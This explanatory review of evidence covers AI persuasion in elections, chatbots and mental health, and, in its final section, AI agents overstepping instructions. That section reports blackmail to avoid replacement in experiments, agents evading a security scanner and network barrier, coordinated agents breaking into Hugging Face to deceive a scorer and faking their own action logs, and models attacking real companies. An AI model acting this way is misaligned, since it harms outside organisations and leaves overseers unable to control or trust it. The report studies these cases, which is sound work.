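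Lost races are no better than won races as evidence of whether AI advertisements work. Supporters of Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate in Texas, used AI to show his Republican opponent dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won that primary and then lost the general election, in which his side also used AI. Judging the advertisements by these results would imply that they work in primaries and fail in general elections. Candidates who are behind or short of money may also be more likely to use cheap advertisements, and would then lose more often even if the advertisements helped. Nearly all the spending on AI advertisements was on the Republican side, so anything that hurt Republicans nationally would make the advertisements look ineffective.

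The researchers found the advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for images that looked artificial. Many states do not require labels, so this method would miss realistic advertisements that had no label. Voters who said the AI advertisements were obviously fake may have been thinking only of the ones they had spotted.

More fundamentally, the midterms were a weak test of what the experiments had measured. In the debater experiments, the AI answered voters' objections, making an average of 37 factual claims. A video of a politician in a Trojan horse is an ordinary attack advertisement made with new software, and it does not respond to what a voter says.

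### From one conversation to an electorate

A large effect on each person can produce a very small one on an election. As a rough guide,

shift in the electorate = share of voters reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect left on polling day

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The share may be higher elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used one for information relevant to their choice in Britain's 2024 election.

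Suppose that every chatbot those 8% of Americans used had argued for the same candidate, and that the effect was 2.5 points, with a third of it left on polling day. The average voter's support for the candidate would then rise by

0.08 × 2.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07 points

The table applies the same formula to other cases. The shares reached in the last two rows are invented, and every row assumes nobody on the other side is campaigning with AI.

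| Case | Share reached | Effect per conversation | Share left | Overall shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots people already consult back one candidate | 8% | 2.5 points | 1/3 | 0.07 points |
| The same chatbots back one side of a ballot measure | 8% | 10 points | 1/3 | 0.27 points |
| A campaign texts half of all voters and 2% of those reply at length | 1% | 2.5 points | 1/3 | 0.008 points |
| Every voter has a conversation on the eve of the election | 100% | 2.5 points | All | 2.5 points |

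Only the last case comes close to the experimental result, because an experiment reaches everyone in its treatment group and usually measures their opinions minutes later. Based on these numbers, ballot measures, and perhaps obscure local races, also appear more exposed than presidential elections because voters are less committed.

Reaching voters is the hardest part for a campaign. Participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would otherwise keep up a demanding political discussion with a machine. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters also hear from family, news and the other party. If rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, the net effect depends only on the difference in their reach. If one side reached 8% of voters and the other 6%, the net effect would be a quarter of the figures in the first two rows.

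Even 0.07 points could matter in a close election. If it corresponded to the same percentage of votes, about 3,300 people in an electorate of five million would change sides. That would shift the margin by about 6,700 votes, more than the winning margin in some elections.

The formula could also understate the effect, since it counts only one conversation per person. Someone who discusses the news with a chatbot every day might be pushed a little further each time, or might stop being swayed after the first week. Nobody knows which, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying it. A company that quietly biased a popular chatbot would also avoid the trouble campaigns have reaching people.

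### What the election evidence could have missed

Neither the review of the 2024 cases nor the reactions to the 2026 advertisements could have detected a shift of one percentage point. A better method would be to compare similar races with and without AI advertisements, but even this runs out of races. Suppose that results typically differ from the final polls by about 4 points for reasons unconnected with AI. Detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would then take

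n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 4² / 1² ≈ 250

races in each group. That makes 500 in all, which is more than the number of seats in Congress up for election in 2026. With 20 races in each group, researchers could reliably detect only an effect of about 3.5 points.

Randomising individual voters, as in the experiments that changed people's social media feeds, is more promising. To detect a rise in a candidate's support from 50% to 51%, researchers would need to know the votes of about 39,000 people in each group. That is feasible for a large campaign if everyone in the treatment group talks to the chatbot. If only one in 20 does, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.05 percentage points and the trial needs about 16 million people per group. Researchers could limit the trial to people who had already agreed to talk, but they may be easier to persuade than other voters.

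AI did not shift the 2024 or 2026 elections by enough to be obvious to everyone. Given the exposure figures, the experiments offered little reason to expect that it would. Predictions of large, visible disruption have therefore done badly, but predictions of shifts of a few tenths of a point remain untested.

### What chatbots tell voters

Researchers have also tested whether ordinary chatbots, without instructions to persuade anyone, spread falsehoods about elections. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six of them in 2026. He asked them about conspiracy theories, had them try to identify deepfakes, and requested deceptive images such as a dumpster full of ballots. According to Bode and Groome, the chatbots' handling of conspiracy theories was promising.

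The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, got a similar result with prompts designed to elicit misleading claims. In its *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), no model affirmed such claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers 22% of the time and Google's Gemini did so 18% of the time.

Practical questions may matter more, since most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts. A wrong polling date can keep someone from voting even if it doesn't change their opinion of any candidate. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that answers about who can vote and when, where and how to do it were mostly about 92% to 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English.

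These tests provide evidence about safeguards and accuracy but not about votes, and they provide little evidence about a chatbot that a campaign has set up to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second model to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download an open model like Llama and run it without a company's safeguards.

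The people being persuaded are unlikely to notice the errors. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

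## Does using chatbots harm people's mental health?

On average, talking to a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a month seems to have little effect on people's mental health. But psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions got worse while they were using a chatbot. Nobody knows how often chatbots make people seriously ill, because the trials have been far too small to measure this and clinical records don't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

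### Three million conversations

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ordinary use of ChatGPT and ran a randomised trial. To study ordinary use, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had a language model label more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

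The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, each of whom had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The heavy users' conversations contained more of every sign. Still, among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed most of the signs rarely or never. A few showed them in more than half of their conversations, which an average over all users would obscure.

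In a survey of 4,076 users, people who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to show more of the signs, which gives the labels some support. Only a minority considered it a friend, even among heavy users. The survey was a pop-up that people could ignore, so those who answered may not be typical.

A small group of heavy users had increasingly emotional conversations with ChatGPT over the months of the study. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those users' lives had caused the change.

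### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to receive daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or no prompts. This made nine groups, each with about 109 people who finished.

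Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Only some of the comparisons Fang and colleagues report relied on random assignment.

| Comparison | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Chance | Less loneliness and dependence with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
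| Personal topics against free choice | Chance | More loneliness but less dependence, after the same adjustment |
| More daily use against less | Participants' own choices | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less socialising |
| End of the study against the start | No comparison group | Slightly less loneliness, and less socialising |

The third result looks most like evidence of harm. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individuals ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28, and those who went beyond five chose to do so. ChatGPT may have made the heavy users lonelier, or lonelier people may have kept talking to it. People who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, which is some evidence for the second explanation. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score, but that only partly separates the two explanations.

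The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, so differences in use accounted for about 5% of the variation.

Even the first two comparisons are less reliable than they look, because they adjust for time spent with ChatGPT, which itself depended on whether people were assigned voice or text. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people with text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than most of the text group, but the adjustment compares them with someone typical of the engaging-voice group. It would be safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they spent.

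About 61% of the people recruited did not finish, which could also bias the comparisons if different kinds of people dropped out of different groups. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed anything that happened in the first few days.

Loneliness fell over the month, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season might explain the fall, because the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

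### Who chooses to talk

The two methods produced different results about voice. In ordinary use, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that a human-sounding voice draws people into emotional conversations, and by Fang and colleagues' measures the text conversations were more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice, and a developer with only the records of ordinary use could mistake that for an effect of the voice itself.

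This shows what random assignment can add. But the trial may have missed effects on those people. Nearly 70% of its participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and many had to discuss assigned topics. The trial also ended before OpenAI released, and soon withdrew, an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

### Later trials

Later researchers randomised factors that the first trial had let participants choose or had not compared. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered an open model's internal activity to make it friendlier or colder by measured amounts. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

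People with the friendlier versions were sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. Their emotional health was no different from that of people with the colder versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05). So in this trial friendliness increased attachment, but its average effect on emotional health over a month was very small at most.

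Here too, averages can hide effects on a minority. Among people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about four more in every hundred (one in 23) came to want the conversations more while liking them less. That is about twice the increase in the invented prediction about companion apps. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early signal of dependency, but it is not a clinical diagnosis.

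Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and installed software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or wider well-being.

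About 84% of these people mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. A chatbot may therefore make people slightly lonelier even if they don't treat it as a friend. However, participants knew that they were giving up AI and may have expected to feel better. People who had spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, which is a reason to doubt that long sessions made the heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial lonelier.

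Other trials have found that chatbots have no average effect on loneliness, or that they have a benefit. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Using a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting another student did reduce it. The chatbot temporarily improved students' mood, and the researchers stress that they found no evidence of harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games, with no overall difference in loneliness between the groups.

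Chatbots can also be used as a treatment. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which people with these symptoms improved more with a chatbot than on a waiting list. It would be a mistake to apply that result to general assistants or companion apps, which have different aims.

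Studies that follow people for longer have found worse outcomes, but they did not randomly assign participants. According to Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who talked to chatbots more felt lonelier soon afterwards, and lonelier people also talked to chatbots more.

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland compared Reddit posts that nearly 2,000 users of Replika, a companion app, wrote in the year before and the year after they started using it. Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества* reports that signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased relative to comparison groups. But the 18 people the researchers interviewed said they had turned to AI companions when they were lonely, bereaved or going through a break-up, so those troubles, rather than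 the app, could explain the increase.

### Users in crisis

None of these trials could establish how often chatbots contribute to psychosis or suicide. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a psychotic episode in a given month and that using a chatbot doubles the risk. A trial of 981 people would expect about 0.1 cases if nobody used a chatbot and 0.2 if everyone did. By the usual formula, detecting the difference with 80% power would take

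n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.0001 × 0.9999 + 0.0002 × 0.9998] / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

people in each group. Even if none of the 981 had an episode, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to about 1 in 330. Yet an extra case per 10,000 people would mean 80,000 a month among 800 million users.

Company records cover enough people to include rare mental health crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so these shares would be at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard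 to detect and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

These are not numbers of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Even with a perfect grader,

users in distress = those who would be in distress anyway + those ChatGPT made worse − those it helped

Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning. If 120 of every 100,000 would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT, it has caused 30 cases on balance, but if 180 would have been, it has prevented 30. Researchers cannot tell which is true from the conversations alone.

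A weekly share also measures how many people are in distress, not how many have become distressed. Someone who talks about suicide every week for ten weeks is counted in ten weekly figures. A rate of harm would count that person once, and only if ChatGPT had made their distress worse.

### Patients and plaintiffs

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard predicted that chatbots could reinforce delusions in people prone to them. Aarhus University reports that his team later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found 181 mentions of chatbots in patients' notes, according to Futurism. The team identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse or more fixed delusions.

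This is reasonable evidence that what Østergaard predicted does happen, but it doesn't show how often. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but many of those patients may never have used a chatbot, and staff may not have asked the ones who did. The notes also can't show which patients would have got worse anyway.

*AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), the OECD incident monitor's entry on the Danish study, states in its machine-written text that chatbot use has "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The Danish researchers had called the consequences "potentially harmful". Anyone who counts the entry as a confirmed case of harm is relying on a causal claim that the researchers did not make.

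Reports on single patients give more detail about the order of events. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed online media contained coded messages for him. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little, and his parents said he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot might have interfered with his recovery without having started the illness. The psychiatrists in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* considered the chatbot one of several factors in their patient's decline, but not the main cause of his psychosis.

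*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. It concludes that the existing cases can suggest how chatbots might worsen delusions but cannot establish that they do. That is right, but a doctor treating someone whose chatbot agrees with his delusions has good reason to intervene before there is better evidence.

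Kirk and colleagues note that families have also brought lawsuits after the deaths of young users. A lawsuit can uncover evidence that researchers rarely see, including a person's whole history with a chatbot. But lawyers choose cases with terrible outcomes, and a court's decision about who is responsible for one death doesn't show how many deaths chatbots cause. Many suits end before a court rules on the cause. Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled claims over harm to minors, according to a January 2026 headline in ZDNet Korea's *외로우신가요...챗봇보다 낯선 이에게 문자하세요*.

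### Safe replies, and safe for whom

OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates along with an update to GPT-5 meant to improve its replies to people in distress. The company tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and also estimated the change in real use. A failure is a reply that does not fully meet OpenAI's own standards.

| Kind of conversation | Failures in the test, old version | Failures in the test, new version | Fall in the test | Fall in real use |
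|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test correctly predicted the direction of change in all three cases but overstated two of the improvements. Real use had also changed in other ways because OpenAI was adding further safeguards. All of these figures depend on what counts as a good reply, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

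A reply can also look safe to someone who knows nothing about the user. A plan for losing weight quickly may suit many people but endanger someone recovering from an eating disorder who hasn't mentioned it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing about the user changes safety ratings. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money. Another language model then rated the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for particular people. Health care and finance professionals had written profiles of these people, some of whom were ill, poor and isolated.

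When rated without a user profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable people and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable. A rating for a generic user is therefore least reliable for the most vulnerable people.

Real users might supply the missing information, so Kempermann and colleagues tried adding up to five facts about the person to each question. This did not close the gap, whether they chose the facts that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals thought most relevant.

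The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not check the model's ratings against ratings by people. A model that has just read about someone's debts and illnesses might give almost any advice a low rating. The questions were also about health and money in general, and nobody followed the advice. Still, developers who test replies to people in distress could easily add profiles like these, and a good score without them provides little information about vulnerable users.

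### Introducing a safeguard at random

A developer could test whether better replies prevent serious harm by introducing a safeguard to users at different times, in random order. OpenAI has had opportunities to do this. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, and planned to let people add trusted contacts.

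Suppose OpenAI identified users whose messages showed signs of suicidal planning, then gave a new safeguard to a random half of them immediately and to the other half six months later. Researchers could compare how many people in each half needed hospital treatment for self-harm in the meantime. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.6% (both figures are invented), they would need about 17,300 people in each half. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week, so 23 million weekly users would include enough people.

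The same study on all users would be impractical. If another 50 in every 100,000 people needed treatment without ever showing signs of distress to ChatGPT, they would dilute the safeguard's measured effect so much that each half of the study would need about 230 million people.

Hospital records would show harm even if nobody had written "chatbot" in a patient's notes, and unlike a questionnaire, they would include people too ill to answer. But researchers would have to link the records to ChatGPT accounts, which raises serious privacy problems. Phang and colleagues believe users should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. People who agreed might be less ill than those who refused, but the comparison between the two halves of the group that agreed would still be fair.

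Making some people wait for a safeguard that might save their lives is hard to justify if the developer already has good evidence that it works and can give it to everyone at once. The delay is easier to justify when the safeguard is untested, since a change that sends people to a helpline might also discourage some of them from talking about suicide at all. An independent committee could watch the results and end the delay as soon as the benefit was clear.

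A fall in hospital treatment would show that the safeguard helped, but not that ChatGPT had been causing the harm, because a good reply can also help someone whose crisis had nothing to do with a chatbot.

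## Have AI agents overstepped their instructions outside the laboratory?

AI agents have overstepped their instructions outside the laboratory, and in 2026 some broke into the computer systems of real organisations. The best-documented cases happened while developers were testing agents or using them internally. In most of these cases, the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task or get a good score, rather than to protect themselves as in the best-known experiments. Nobody knows how often agents overstep their instructions in ordinary use.

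### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent works against the organisation that deployed it. The researchers gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from three other companies did so in about 80%. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments.

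People have predicted from these results that agents will sometimes do what their instructions forbid when it helps them reach a goal. They have also made the narrower prediction that agents will do so for the motives in the scenarios, such as avoiding replacement. An incident can confirm the first prediction without confirming the second.

### Lessons from ape research

The most thorough criticism of such experiments came from the UK AI Security Institute, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers relied heavily on anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim,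 and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues give a similar example from AI. A researcher suggested TaskRabbit to GPT-4 and operated the website for the model, but GPT-4 is often said to have hired a worker there and lied to him about being blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. The prompts are not public.

Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies lack a proper control condition. In one well-known study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers told the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Other studies give a model two conflicting instructions and treat any wavering as sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as one in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is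 better. The model might waver just as much, and nobody would find it alarming.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail scenario was contrived. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that it ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the result shows models can behave unethically but reveals little about how often they would do so in less artificial circumstances.

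This is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to dismiss the experiment, because real work can also put an agent under pressure and leave it no permitted way to succeed. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim scheming is impossible, and say they want better methods because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

Later laboratory work has addressed some of these objections. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the agent's long-term goals, the pressure on it, the hints it receives and the degree of oversight to see which of these change the agent's behaviour. The paper warns that its scenarios are designed to elicit scheming and that its rates are not estimates of how common scheming is in real use. Better controls can help explain why an agent misbehaves in a test, but researchers need records from outside the laboratory to find out whether agents misbehave there.

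### Reports from ordinary use

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept several of these criticisms and try to answer them with evidence from real use. They searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or links to conversations with AI systems. From nearly 3.4 million posts made between October 2025 and March 2026, one language model picked out 183,420 that might show an AI acting deceptively or against its user's wishes. A second model scored those from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

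They call these incidents "scheming-related", a much wider category than scheming. It includes cases where an agent openly ignores an instruction. About three-quarters of the incidents got the lowest qualifying score, and none got a 9.

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which were not written to provoke such behavior. The incident is good evidence for the broad prediction, and it comes from ordinary use. Like the models in the blackmail experiments, the agent put pressure on a person who stood in its way, although its aim was to get code accepted.

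The total of 698 is less reliable than the best individual cases. The second model passed about one in 205 of the posts it scored. If it wrongly passed one in 400, about 460 of the 895 posts it passed would be errors. The researchers compared its scores with two experts' scores on 52 posts and found good agreement, but 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate that low. Some screenshots may also be fake, although the researchers told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and anything that looked like an ordinary mistake.

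The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possibly relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reasonably argue that growing discussion cannot explain the whole increase. But they had no count of tasks, so growing use of agents could also explain the rise, as it could with the incident databases. Their method does find technical incidents that newspapers would ignore.

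### OpenAI's long-running agent

A developer using its own agents internally can see much more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around it.

In one case, OpenAI asked an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model for a public competition, and to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The competition's instructions said to submit results to a public website. The agent followed the competition's instructions instead, and spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that should have kept it off the internet.

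Summerfield and colleagues might point out that the model had two conflicting instructions and had to disobey one of them. That conflict could explain why it tried to submit the results publicly, but not why it broke through a security barrier to do so.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions to get past the scanner. This clearly evaded a control, but the model told the user about the disguise in its comments, so the case is a poor example of hiding from people.

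OpenAI says its existing tests had missed these failures. It paused access to the model, added safeguards and then restored limited access. In the following weeks, it saw no serious evasion of those safeguards. The competition case happened during an internal evaluation, so this account of internal use partly describes a test.

### The Hugging Face breach

The largest incident also began as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. The benchmark mistakenly included programs that nobody could break into through the specified weakness, an estimated 30% to 40% of the total.

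According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

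The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret codes. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their work and reject any code obtained by a forbidden method. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and sought to learn more about it from Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the codes.

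The agents did not mistake the attack for part of their task. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server", and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that Hugging Face was a permitted target. One agent refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined in.

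METR had language models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
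| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

METR had no time to check these labels in detail. The researchers had about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The copies reading the records sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Individual labels may therefore be wrong, but the agents' messages and the projects they organised also focused mainly on the scorer.

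### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

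The incidents involved three different models, and each responded differently to signs that its targets were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and in one or more of them reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
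- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

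Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits most of what happened, since the models had instructions to break in and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on. In two of them, it concluded that the company must be part of the exercise, an assumption that a cautious employee would have checked with somebody.

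Anthropic suggests that its newer models may respond better, because only the newest of the three stopped by itself. But the models faced different situations, and Anthropic acknowledges that this was not a controlled comparison.

### Which prediction came true?

The UK AI Security Institute has also reported 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Much of the record of such behaviour comes from tests.

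| Incidents | Setting | Number of opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X collected by Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Ordinary use | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-running agent | Internal use, including an internal test | Not published |
| Hugging Face breach | Test that reached real systems | Tens of thousands of agents |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Tests that reached real systems | 141,006 runs |
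| UK AI Security Institute's report | Cyber tests | 122 runs |

The broad prediction has come true. Agents have broken explicit rules, evaded security controls and harmed people and organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. Anthropic's models were plausibly following instructions in much of what they did, but this is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face breach, where the agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One researcher told METR that those agents' training had included working with other agents. They may have treated other agents' requests as new instructions, but nobody with authority over them had asked for the attack.

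The evidence for the narrow prediction is much weaker. None of METR's categories concerns avoiding shutdown or replacement. Some of the behavior was close to the opposite of blackmailing someone to avoid replacement. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs or ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned that a sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already poor.

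At least 20% of the agents in METR's records expressed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% successfully faked some entries, though METR found only small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. Bengio and colleagues had reported in February 2026 that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often, and the agents' behaviour fits an extreme form of that problem.

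A mundane motive, such as wanting a good score, is only slightly reassuring. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whatever the agents wanted, and an agent that wants a good score may have reason to deceive whoever checks its work. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot".

The breach also weakens the objection that Anthropic's researchers left the model in the blackmail scenario no legitimate way to reach its goal. ExploitGym's developers accidentally did the same by setting some agents impossible tasks, and METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones with those tasks. They could still have reported that the tasks were impossible, just as the models in the blackmail scenario could have accepted their replacement.

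Nobody has yet shown that the impossible tasks caused the breach. That would require a control of the kind Summerfield and colleagues asked for, in which similar agents work on tasks they can solve. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to determine whether particular training caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes deal with the cause. These questions were outside the scope that METR agreed with OpenAI.

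### How often do agents overstep?

These incidents don't show how often agents overstep their instructions in ordinary use. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute's figure is 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, mainly because the Institute counted unsanctioned actions of any kind, while Anthropic counted only break-ins at outside organisations, which could not happen in runs where the model never reached the internet.

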